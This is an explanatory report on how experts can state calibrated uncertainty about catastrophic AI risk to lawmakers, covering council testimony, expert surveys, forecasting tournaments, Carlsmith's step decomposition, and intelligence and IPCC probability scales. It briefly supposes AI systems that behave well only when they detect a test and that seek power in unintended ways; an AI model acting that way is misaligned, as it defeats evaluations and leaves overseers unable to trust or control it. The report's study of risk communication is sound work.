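# Communicating calibrated uncertainty about catastrophic AI risk to lawmakers and regulators

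## What lawmakers and regulators need from a statement of risk

Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate how likely one is from past cases. Lawmakers and regulators still have to decide what to allow, and they depend on experts to tell them how likely the harm is, how good the evidence is and what nobody knows yet.

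The New York City Council heard differing answers about the risk from AI on 5 October 2026. Jacob Coxon, formerly of the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, told members that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three" (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst case (Stan, 2026, *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*).

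### Two channels

Testimony is one of the two main ways statements like these reach officials. A witness speaks for a few minutes, members ask questions, and most people who hear of an answer read about it in a headline. The questions can be traps, sometimes openly so. Jumaane Williams, New York City's Public Advocate, asked the company panel which single guardrail they would resist hardest. According to the press release from the NYC Public Advocate (2026), the question implied that lawmakers should aim for exactly that level. A witness who anticipates this has a reason to answer vaguely, whatever the truth is.

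Headlines can also distort a statement of risk. Coxon's sentence began "On the current path, I think it is more likely than not". The headlines over Gioino's and Stan's articles kept "more likely than not" but dropped both the condition and "I think". BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’* kept the condition when quoting Coxon but cut "I think". Editors short of space routinely make small cuts like these, but the condition was probably the part that mattered most to a council considering ten bills, since a different path might have different odds.

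The other channel is the safety submission, a long technical document that a company or operator sends to a body that must decide, for example, whether to license a reactor or let an aircraft fly. Its readers can take weeks over it and send it back with questions. Caveats are more likely to be kept in this channel, but a minister who reads only the summary won't see those that appear only in the full text.

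A legislator wants to know roughly how big the risk is, whether experts agree, and which available measures would change it. Legislators can usually do without the fault analysis. A regulator ruling on one system needs that analysis in full, because the regulator's job is to find the step that fails.

### The terms

Both channels use a handful of terms that people easily muddle. An imaginary case helps to fix them: an ageing dam above a town.

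*Likelihood* is how probable an outcome is, expressed in words or numbers, as in "The dam has a 2% chance of failing in the next ten years." A usable statement of likelihood names the event, the period and any conditions. Coxon's sentence had a condition but no date. Turner's "roughly one in three" referred to takeover, while Coxon spoke of losing control, so the two figures may not describe the same event.

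A *confidence level* describes how strong the evidence for a judgement is and how far experts agree on it. The dam's engineers might add, "We have low confidence in the 2%, because we have drilled only two boreholes." The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Its *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2017) bases confidence on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on the level of expert agreement.

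American intelligence analysts work under a stricter rule. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, forbids them in its *Analytic Standards* (2015) to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The rule is there because combining the two confused senior readers, as researchers at the National Intelligence University, which teaches intelligence staff, could tell from the questions those readers asked. In the same way, a town councillor who hears "low confidence" may take it to mean "probably nothing to worry about", when the engineers are warning that their 2% could easily be 10%.

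*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The engineers are well calibrated if, of all the dams to which they give a 2% chance of failure, about one in fifty fails. The outcome at a single dam cannot show whether they are calibrated. Calibration is also not enough by itself, since an engineer who gave every dam the national average failure rate would be calibrated but would not help any particular town judge the risk from its own dam. The IPCC uses the term "calibrated language" in a different sense, to mean an agreed vocabulary for uncertainty, which an author can use correctly and still get the probabilities wrong.

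*Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the full list of outcomes. For example, two geologists might disagree about whether the hillside under a dam is moving, and neither can list all the ways it might give way. Forecasts for the Channel Tunnel between England and France faced the same problem. Most forecasters left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferries, an error that more careful arithmetic on the same model would not have fixed. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still had fewer passengers than they had predicted.

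*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, and someone must decide whether to accept it. For example, a new spillway and an alarm system might reduce a dam's chance of failing to 0.1%, and a ministry would have to decide whether that is low enough. The UK Ministry of Defence's *System Safety Risk Management* (2019) requires equipment projects to reduce residual risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth.

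A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The dam's safety case might be an argument from the boreholes, spillway tests and inspection records that the dam is safe with the water no higher than forty metres. If the operator raises the water to fifty, the argument no longer applies. Similarly, a developer's argument that an AI model is safe for answering customers' questions does not cover using the model with a company's passwords and an internet connection.

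Safety cases grew out of disasters, including the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The UK Ministry of Defence wants a safety case to show, among other things, that all identified risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The residual risk therefore leaves out any hazard that nobody has thought of, and under deep uncertainty experts are unsure of the list of hazards itself. *AI safety cases*, a page on the forum LessWrong, follows the older model closely, listing the setting, hazards, controls and residual risk among the usual contents. Developers who use that model for AI will also leave unidentified hazards out of the residual risk.

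### Chance and ignorance

A fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six. The player knows everything relevant about the die, so further study will not improve the estimate.

Suppose the player can see only three faces of the die, none of them a six, and paper covers the other three. Each hidden face could have any number from one to six, so the chance of rolling a six is 0, 1/6, 1/3 or 1/2, depending on how many sixes are hidden. To get a single figure, the player has to make an assumption about the hidden faces. If each is equally likely to have any of the six numbers, the average chance is 1/12, or about 8%. If zero, one, two and three hidden sixes are equally likely, it is 1/4. Both assumptions sound reasonable, but neither is based on seeing the hidden faces, and their answers differ by a factor of three.

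The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921 between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. The distinction matters to officials because the remedies differ. With the fair die, they can only decide whether to play. With the papered die, they can also pay to look under the paper. If peeling one face reveals a six, the chance of rolling a six is between 1/6 and 1/2. If it reveals another number, the chance is at most 1/3. Testing requirements, incident reporting and outside audits similarly give officials information that can narrow the range of possible risk.

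AI catastrophe looks much more like a die with its faces papered over than an ordinary die, and perhaps the players also dispute how many faces it has. An AI researcher and a casino can both say "one in three" and mean the same likelihood, but base it on very different evidence. A listener can tell the two estimates apart only if the speaker also describes that evidence.

### Whether a number is necessary

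Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, called the companies' inability to quantify the risk "troubling at best", BKReader reported. Her complaint is natural, but lawmakers may be able to act without a number.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, argues that lawmakers do not need exact probabilities to act on AI risk. Tokson was responding to computer scientists who argued in the publication AI Snake Oil that AI's extinction risk is too uncertain a basis for policy. Tokson points out that governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact figures. When a new technology carries a nontrivial chance of catastrophe, officials may reasonably choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts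 put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or higher, and treats that figure as the experts' best guess, not a measurement, but considers it enough to justify paying attention to the risk.

Maximin does not require a precise probability, but it applies only when the chance of catastrophe is nontrivial, and somebody has to make that judgement and defend it. The rule also requires a list of the worst outcomes for every option. People who oppose slowing AI down point to a different worst outcome, in which a hostile state builds the technology first.

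Climate researchers have had a similar disagreement. Some hold that future emissions are too uncertain to support probabilities for future climates. Others answer that when experts decline to give probabilities, people who know less will supply their own. The second view seems right about hearings, because a council member who gets no figure from four companies will rely on Turner's one in three or a private guess.

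A statement of risk can also be useful to legislators without a number, and ODNI's standards are a good guide to what it should include. Analysts have to explain the basis for a judgement and distinguish information from assumptions. They should also work out what follows if an assumption is wrong, name the signs that would change the judgement, and say whether it has changed since they last gave it. A company witness could cover most of this in a minute, for example by saying that no figure would be defensible, that the chance is nonetheless too high to ignore, that current tests could miss a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, and that one confirmed case of this in a released model would make the witness much more worried.

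### Honesty and credibility

A statement of risk is honest here if it matches the speaker's evidence and beliefs, including their limits. Both exaggeration and excessive caution fail this test. A witness who privately thinks the chance is one in ten, but tells a committee only that "we cannot rule it out", has misled the committee even though the statement is true. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to lower the risk of being wrong. "I can't quantify it" is honest from a witness who has tried and failed, but not from one who has an internal estimate. The committee can't tell which kind of witness it has heard without asking what work the company has done.

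ODNI goes further and counts a judgement as accurate only if the customer receives the message that the analyst meant to send. This standard is hard for witnesses to meet because they don't write the headlines about their testimony, but they can often guess which half of a sentence an editor will keep and put any condition on their claim in that half.

Credibility, unlike persuasiveness on the day, depends on whether the audience still relies on a speaker after it learns how events turned out. A speaker can lose it without making a mistake. Suppose an expert warns of five unrelated dangers, gives each a 10% chance, and is exactly right about every probability. The chance that none of the five happens is 0.9^5, or about 59%. So, more often than not, an audience that remembers the warnings but forgets the 10% will think the expert raised five false alarms.

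Keeping honesty and credibility apart takes some discipline when looking back at real cases, and four questions help:

1. What did the speaker say, in the exact words, with the caveats?
2. What did the evidence support at the time?
3. What did the audience take away?
4. What happened next?

When a rare disaster does not happen, that is hardly evidence about whether a statement of its risk was good. Yet people tend to start from the outcome and let it colour their other judgements, calling a warning wise if the disaster came and hysterical if it did not. Suppose a legislator thinks two experts are equally likely to be right, and one puts the chance of a disaster this decade at 10% and the other at 1%. If the decade passes without a disaster, the legislator should move only from 50–50 to about 52–48 in favour of the calmer expert, who had given that outcome a 99% chance while the more worried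 expert had given it 90%. A disaster would have moved the split to about 91–9 in favour of the more worried expert.

Warnings are even harder to score when they lead people to reduce the risk. If the ministry builds the spillway because the engineers said 2%, and the dam is still standing ten years later, we still can't tell whether 2% was right for the dam without the spillway.

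## Where probabilities of AI catastrophe come from and whether they can be calibrated

An estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe is either one person's judgement, like Turner's, or a summary of many people's. Researchers collect these judgements in four main ways: surveying people who work on AI, running forecasting tournaments, putting fixed questions to a chosen panel (structured elicitation), and splitting a scenario into steps and multiplying their chances. With all four methods, researchers have no past AI catastrophe to check the answers against.

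### Surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey was the largest of its kind at the time, but only 15% of those contacted took part. It asked most respondents to estimate the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and randomly varied the wording.

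| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. A witness can accurately tell a committee that the same researchers put the risk at 5%, using the median, or at 16%, using the mean.

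The wording of the question also affects the answers. People asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a higher median probability than people asked about extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen and so can't be more likely. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the 2022 edition of the survey produced the same two medians. Wording can have a much larger effect on people outside the field. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, with the lower estimates coming from those who had first seen example odds for other rare events.

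Results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer to nearly the same question at a Harvard event on AI existential risk fell between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. On the other hand, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to core AI safety concepts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe.) In Grace and colleagues' data, researchers who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher figures. The arguments for concern may be good, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them.

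More recent surveys have not settled the matter. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but this measures a policy preference, not a probability. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers 241 language models gave to Grace and colleagues' question. The models very likely learned from text that discussed the earlier surveys, so their 10% estimate adds little independent evidence.

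### Tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better forecasts by having people debate them. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others. The outcomes of forecasts about 2100 would come too late to use for rewards, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the other participants will say.

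The institute published the results in 2023. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives the medians below. Catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
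| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. The specialists may also not have been typical of their fields. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

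The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 these experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The 2050 figure is lower than the 5% that specialists gave in 2022, but different people answered, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The answers also depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's figure for 2100 is 2% if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI can match the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

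Another panel, run by MIT researchers, defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so one very expensive cyberattack would qualify. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause such a catastrophe within five years, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A legislator who hears "0.3%" from one panel and "over 10%" from another should check the definitions before concluding that the experts disagree.

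### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke a catastrophe by 2070 into steps. Hadshar lists four of them, each assuming the ones before:

1. People can build AI systems capable enough to be dangerous, at a feasible cost: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive-looking systems that do: 40%.
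4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 14%. Raising every step by ten points gives 25%, and lowering every step by ten points gives 6%. Few people could defend the difference between 65% and 75% on any of these steps, yet the higher total is about four times the lower one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) illustrates a sceptic's view with steps of 0.5, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which multiply to well under 0.01%.

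The method lets a committee see the steps and argue about them one at a time. The resulting probability covers only the route those steps describe, so other routes to catastrophe would add to it.

### What a track record can show

Forecasters test their accuracy on questions whose answers become known. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a bill passing, 30% to a minister resigning and 10% to a strike, and only the bill passes. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, so the score is about 0.047. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters scored 0.081 on one leaderboard and the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101.

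Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Those forecasts have squared errors of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and specialists 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology.

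The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individuals did no better than a simple rule of forecasting that nothing would change. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about risk this century. The record therefore gives a legislator little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the specialists' 3% over the other.

A longer record of ordinary questions would not help much, because errors about rare events barely change the Brier score. If a disaster does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 1% has a squared error of 0.0001, and one who gave it one in a million has almost none. If the first forecaster also gives 80% to an ordinary event that does happen, and the second gives it 79%, the second's squared error on that event is larger by 0.0041. That is enough to cancel the second forecaster's advantage on about forty of the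 rare events.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Tokson was answering, take this further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They imagine a forecaster, F, who always reports the true probability, and another, G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that F would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of a better Brier score than G.

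That number is so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1%. Testing people on rare events is therefore feasible. The harder problem is that a good record on dam failures or bank collapses would still be weak evidence of skill at forecasting an AI takeover.

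Forecasts of precursor events partly get around this problem. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by 8 May the evaluator METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Results like this suggest that the world is closer to the rapid scenario, for which the median expert gives 10% instead of 2%, but they can't show whether that 10% is right.

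Precursors that involve actual harm have a similar limit. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, either of which could happen even if AI never threatens human control. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

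### Whether the numbers belong in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these probabilities at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that each fails for AI extinction.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, who form a reference class. Human extinction from AI has no such class, and the candidates, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact by combining physics with records of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and the institutions around it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Even among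 the tournament's AI experts, the middle half of the estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

They also argue that a government can't legitimately restrict what people may do without explaining why, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't count as an explanation, particularly if the restriction is costly. They suspect that forecasters' estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it or forecast it. They prefer policies that help across a range of risk estimates and reject restrictions on AI development.

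Forecasters reply that an official who declines to give a number but calls a risk negligible has still made an estimate, and one that is harder to check. Forecasters always have to choose a reference class, and they have done well on political events that looked unique at the time. Combining forecasts also helps. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones. Grace and colleagues add that everybody has to rely on unreliable educated guesses here.

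Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that the numbers are too unreliable to base much on. The tournament doesn't settle whether to adopt a measure that is justified at a 3% risk but not at 0.38%. The reply about combining forecasts is weak because a median can't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share.

Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who did use probability estimates of AI catastrophe to trust forecasting experts over AI experts, but forecasting experts have done worse on the AI questions resolved so far. Those results are weak evidence against the suspicion that forecasters exaggerate everything about AI, although they concern capabilities, not harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but a reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

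The deeper disagreement is about the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. Someone who expects to be exposed to the risk could equally demand that whoever wants to leave AI unrestricted justify it, and no forecast can settle who is right. Another commenter pointed out that, whichever side is right, a lawmaker needs to know how much a law would change the risk, whereas an overall probability of doom already includes a guess about what companies and governments will do.

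### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for more than a probability. Lohn gives the example of another die with three hidden faces. The three visible faces show one star and two blanks.

*Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. One face out of six definitely has a star, so the Belief in a star is 1/6. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome. Two faces are definitely blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The probability is 1/3 if the hidden faces resemble the visible ones.

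For an expert on AI, the same method divides a total of 1 into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Belief is the evidence for catastrophe, and Plausibility is that evidence plus ignorance. Lohn's formula for probability leaves out ignorance and divides the evidence for catastrophe by the sum of the evidence for and against it.

Imagine two experts, Ada and Ben, who each tell a council that the chance of catastrophe is 10%.

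| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 9% | 19% |
| Ben | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 1% | 91% |
| Combined, if their evidence is independent | 0.083 | 0.811 | 0.106 | 8% | 19% |
| Combined, if they read the same evidence | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 5% | 55% |

The council would think Ada and Ben agree. But Ada believes people already know most of what matters, while Ben thinks hardly anyone knows anything yet, so Ben's answer gives the council a stronger reason to fund research first. To bring out such differences, Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

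The answers can also reveal agreement. Lohn shows that two groups whose probabilities of catastrophe are 0.1% and 25% could have the same Belief in it, 0.05%. They would then differ only over how much evidence there is against catastrophe, and a committee could question them about that.

The right way to combine the experts' figures depends on whether their evidence is independent. If it is, the combined case for catastrophe includes every pairing in which both find evidence for it, or one does and the other is ignorant. This gives 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.01, or about 0.083. Yager's rule, which the table uses, counts direct conflict between the experts as ignorance. If Ada and Ben have read the same papers, logarithmic pooling is more suitable. It takes the square root of the product of their figures in each column and rescales the results to add up to 1. Plausibility is 19%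 under Yager's rule and 55% under logarithmic pooling, but a legislator who sees only the final pair of numbers would not know that they depend on this choice.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility also doesn't show what the ignorance is about or whether research could reduce it. The inputs remain personal judgements, and no later event can show whether Ben was right to put ignorance at 0.90. Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can give strange results and that high Plausibility figures may push governments towards more aggressive action. The second effect is a concern because Plausibility rises as knowledge falls. Someone with no evidence either way would have to report a Belief of 0% and a Plausibility of 100%.

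## Words, numbers and confidence levels: what readers understand and whom they trust

Most people would rather describe a risk as "likely" or "possible" than give a percentage. The psychologist Budescu (2016) explains in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that words feel more natural and that numbers can look falsely precise. But such words can convey very little, as American intelligence officers found in 1951.

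### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate saying that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union and its allies "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a cofounder of the CIA office that produced the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because the planning staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

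Kent then put the same question to the colleagues who had approved the wording. One had meant odds of about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. The estimate was the office's twenty-ninth, and Kent wondered whether its members had spent five months seeming to agree when they did not. He told the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (*Studies in Intelligence*, 1964).

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) suggests that each member of a team write down a judgement of the uncertainty before the group discusses it. If Kent's colleagues had done that in numbers, they would have seen before the planning staff did that their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

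Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, drew up a chart instead. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" 75%, give or take 12, "chances about even" 50%, give or take 10, "probably not" 30%, give or take 10, and "almost certainly not" 7%, give or take 5. The bands left a gap from 12% to 20%, so an analyst who thought the chance was one in six had no phrase for it.

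They reserved the word "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and to which nobody could honestly give odds. Writers were never to modify it with an adjective. "Serious possibility" broke this rule, since "serious" suggests odds without committing the writer to any.

Colleagues whom Kent called the poets resisted the chart. They thought it gave language a bogus precision, and they pointed out that many readers are poets too and would miss the precise meaning of a carefully chosen "probable". Kent admitted this was true, deplored it, and gave up trying to get the chart printed in every estimate.

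Kent's office also had trouble declining to estimate. If analysts wrote that a question was impossible to answer, the customer would threaten to ask someone who knew far less. Sometimes the analysts gave in and provided an estimate, but labelled it an assumption for planning. Once, they had to produce tables of how another country might divide its nuclear material among weapons it had not yet built, and printed a warning in red across the tables in case someone separated them from the text.

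### Two official scales

American intelligence agencies eventually adopted a scale, which is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*. The IPCC has its own scale.

| US intelligence term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
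| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US intelligence scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. One with an 85% chance is "very likely" on the US scale but only "likely" on the IPCC's. The IPCC's bands overlap, unlike the American ones, so an IPCC author can correctly call something "likely" whether its chance is 70% or 99%. IPCC authors often give sea-level rise as a "likely" range, which leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside it.

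Even close allies have used different scales to define probability words. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compared the American terms with those of Britain's Defence Intelligence and found that the two scales differed on every phrase. "Unlikely" meant 20–45% on the American scale and 15–20% on the British one.

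Neither scale in the table works well for AI catastrophe. On the American scale, Turner's one-in-three chance of a takeover is "unlikely", a word that few council members would expect from someone so worried. Kent had noticed that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that a reader told it is "improbable" will probably be reassured. The IPCC permits Coxon's phrase, "more likely than not", for anything above 50%, so it covers both a probability just over 50% and near-certainty.

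The difficulty is worse at the bottom of the scales. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. The second figure is 3,800 times the first, yet the IPCC's term for both is "exceptionally unlikely", and the American scale stops at 1%. A developer that calls a catastrophic risk "low" in its report uses a word that neither scale defines as a probability. Speakers need numbers to distinguish between risks this small.

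### Where confidence fits

American intelligence estimates used to give confidence levels without explaining them, as the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons did. ODNI now expects analysts to explain the basis for a confidence level, such as the quantity and quality of sources and how well the analysts understand the subject. Since likelihood and confidence must go in separate sentences, an analyst might write: "An AI takeover by 2050 is very unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgement, because nothing comparable has happened and current tests may miss warning signs."

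IPCC authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, then combine the two into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that these levels are not probabilities. Authors should give an event's likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and they need not then state that confidence. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two ratings. AI takeover seems a clear case of this, so IPCC authors would probably write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no likelihood.

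This filter is sensible for a climate assessment, which contains hundreds of findings, but a legislator with one question about one risk gets more from the American version. "Limited evidence, low agreement" could describe either a harmless mystery or a serious danger. The IPCC's rule does usefully bar authors from writing "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. They may use the phrase only for an event whose probability they put near one half.

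Both organisations struggle to get their own people to follow the rules. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes that critics had found the panel's fifth assessment applied the terms inconsistently, and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. The framework had not changed since 2010. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, by a former American analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments, estimates that only a tiny percentage used the official scale. The analyst proposes four bands instead of seven, because colleagues spent time debating "likely" versus "very likely" when the customer would have accepted either. Four bands may be reasonable for a peace deal, but they would be even less useful than seven for catastrophic risks, where most of the argument is about chances below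 10%.

### What readers understand

A scale of probability terms helps only if readers understand the terms as the writers intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested this with 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. The volunteers read thirteen sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. After each one, they moved a slider to the probability they thought the IPCC authors had in mind, and marked the lowest and highest values those authors could have meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also click to see the IPCC's table of terms. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each term, with one group shown the IPCC's own range and the other a narrower one.

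| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, volunteers' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The table of terms hardly helped. Of the volunteers who could consult it, 6% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely within the IPCC's, compared with 3% of those who couldn't. Printing numbers in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%.

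Some of the confusion about the negative terms may have come from the sentences themselves, since three of the six contained a second negative, such as "very unlikely that hot extremes [...] will not continue". However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, and later results were much the same.

The later study, which Budescu published with three colleagues in 2014, was far larger, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences in one of two formats. One followed the IPCC's practice of defining the terms in a separate table, and the other put the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are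 Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), the public's average reading of "very unlikely" was 41%. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of interpretations matched the IPCC's meaning, rising to 40% when the numbers appeared beside the words.

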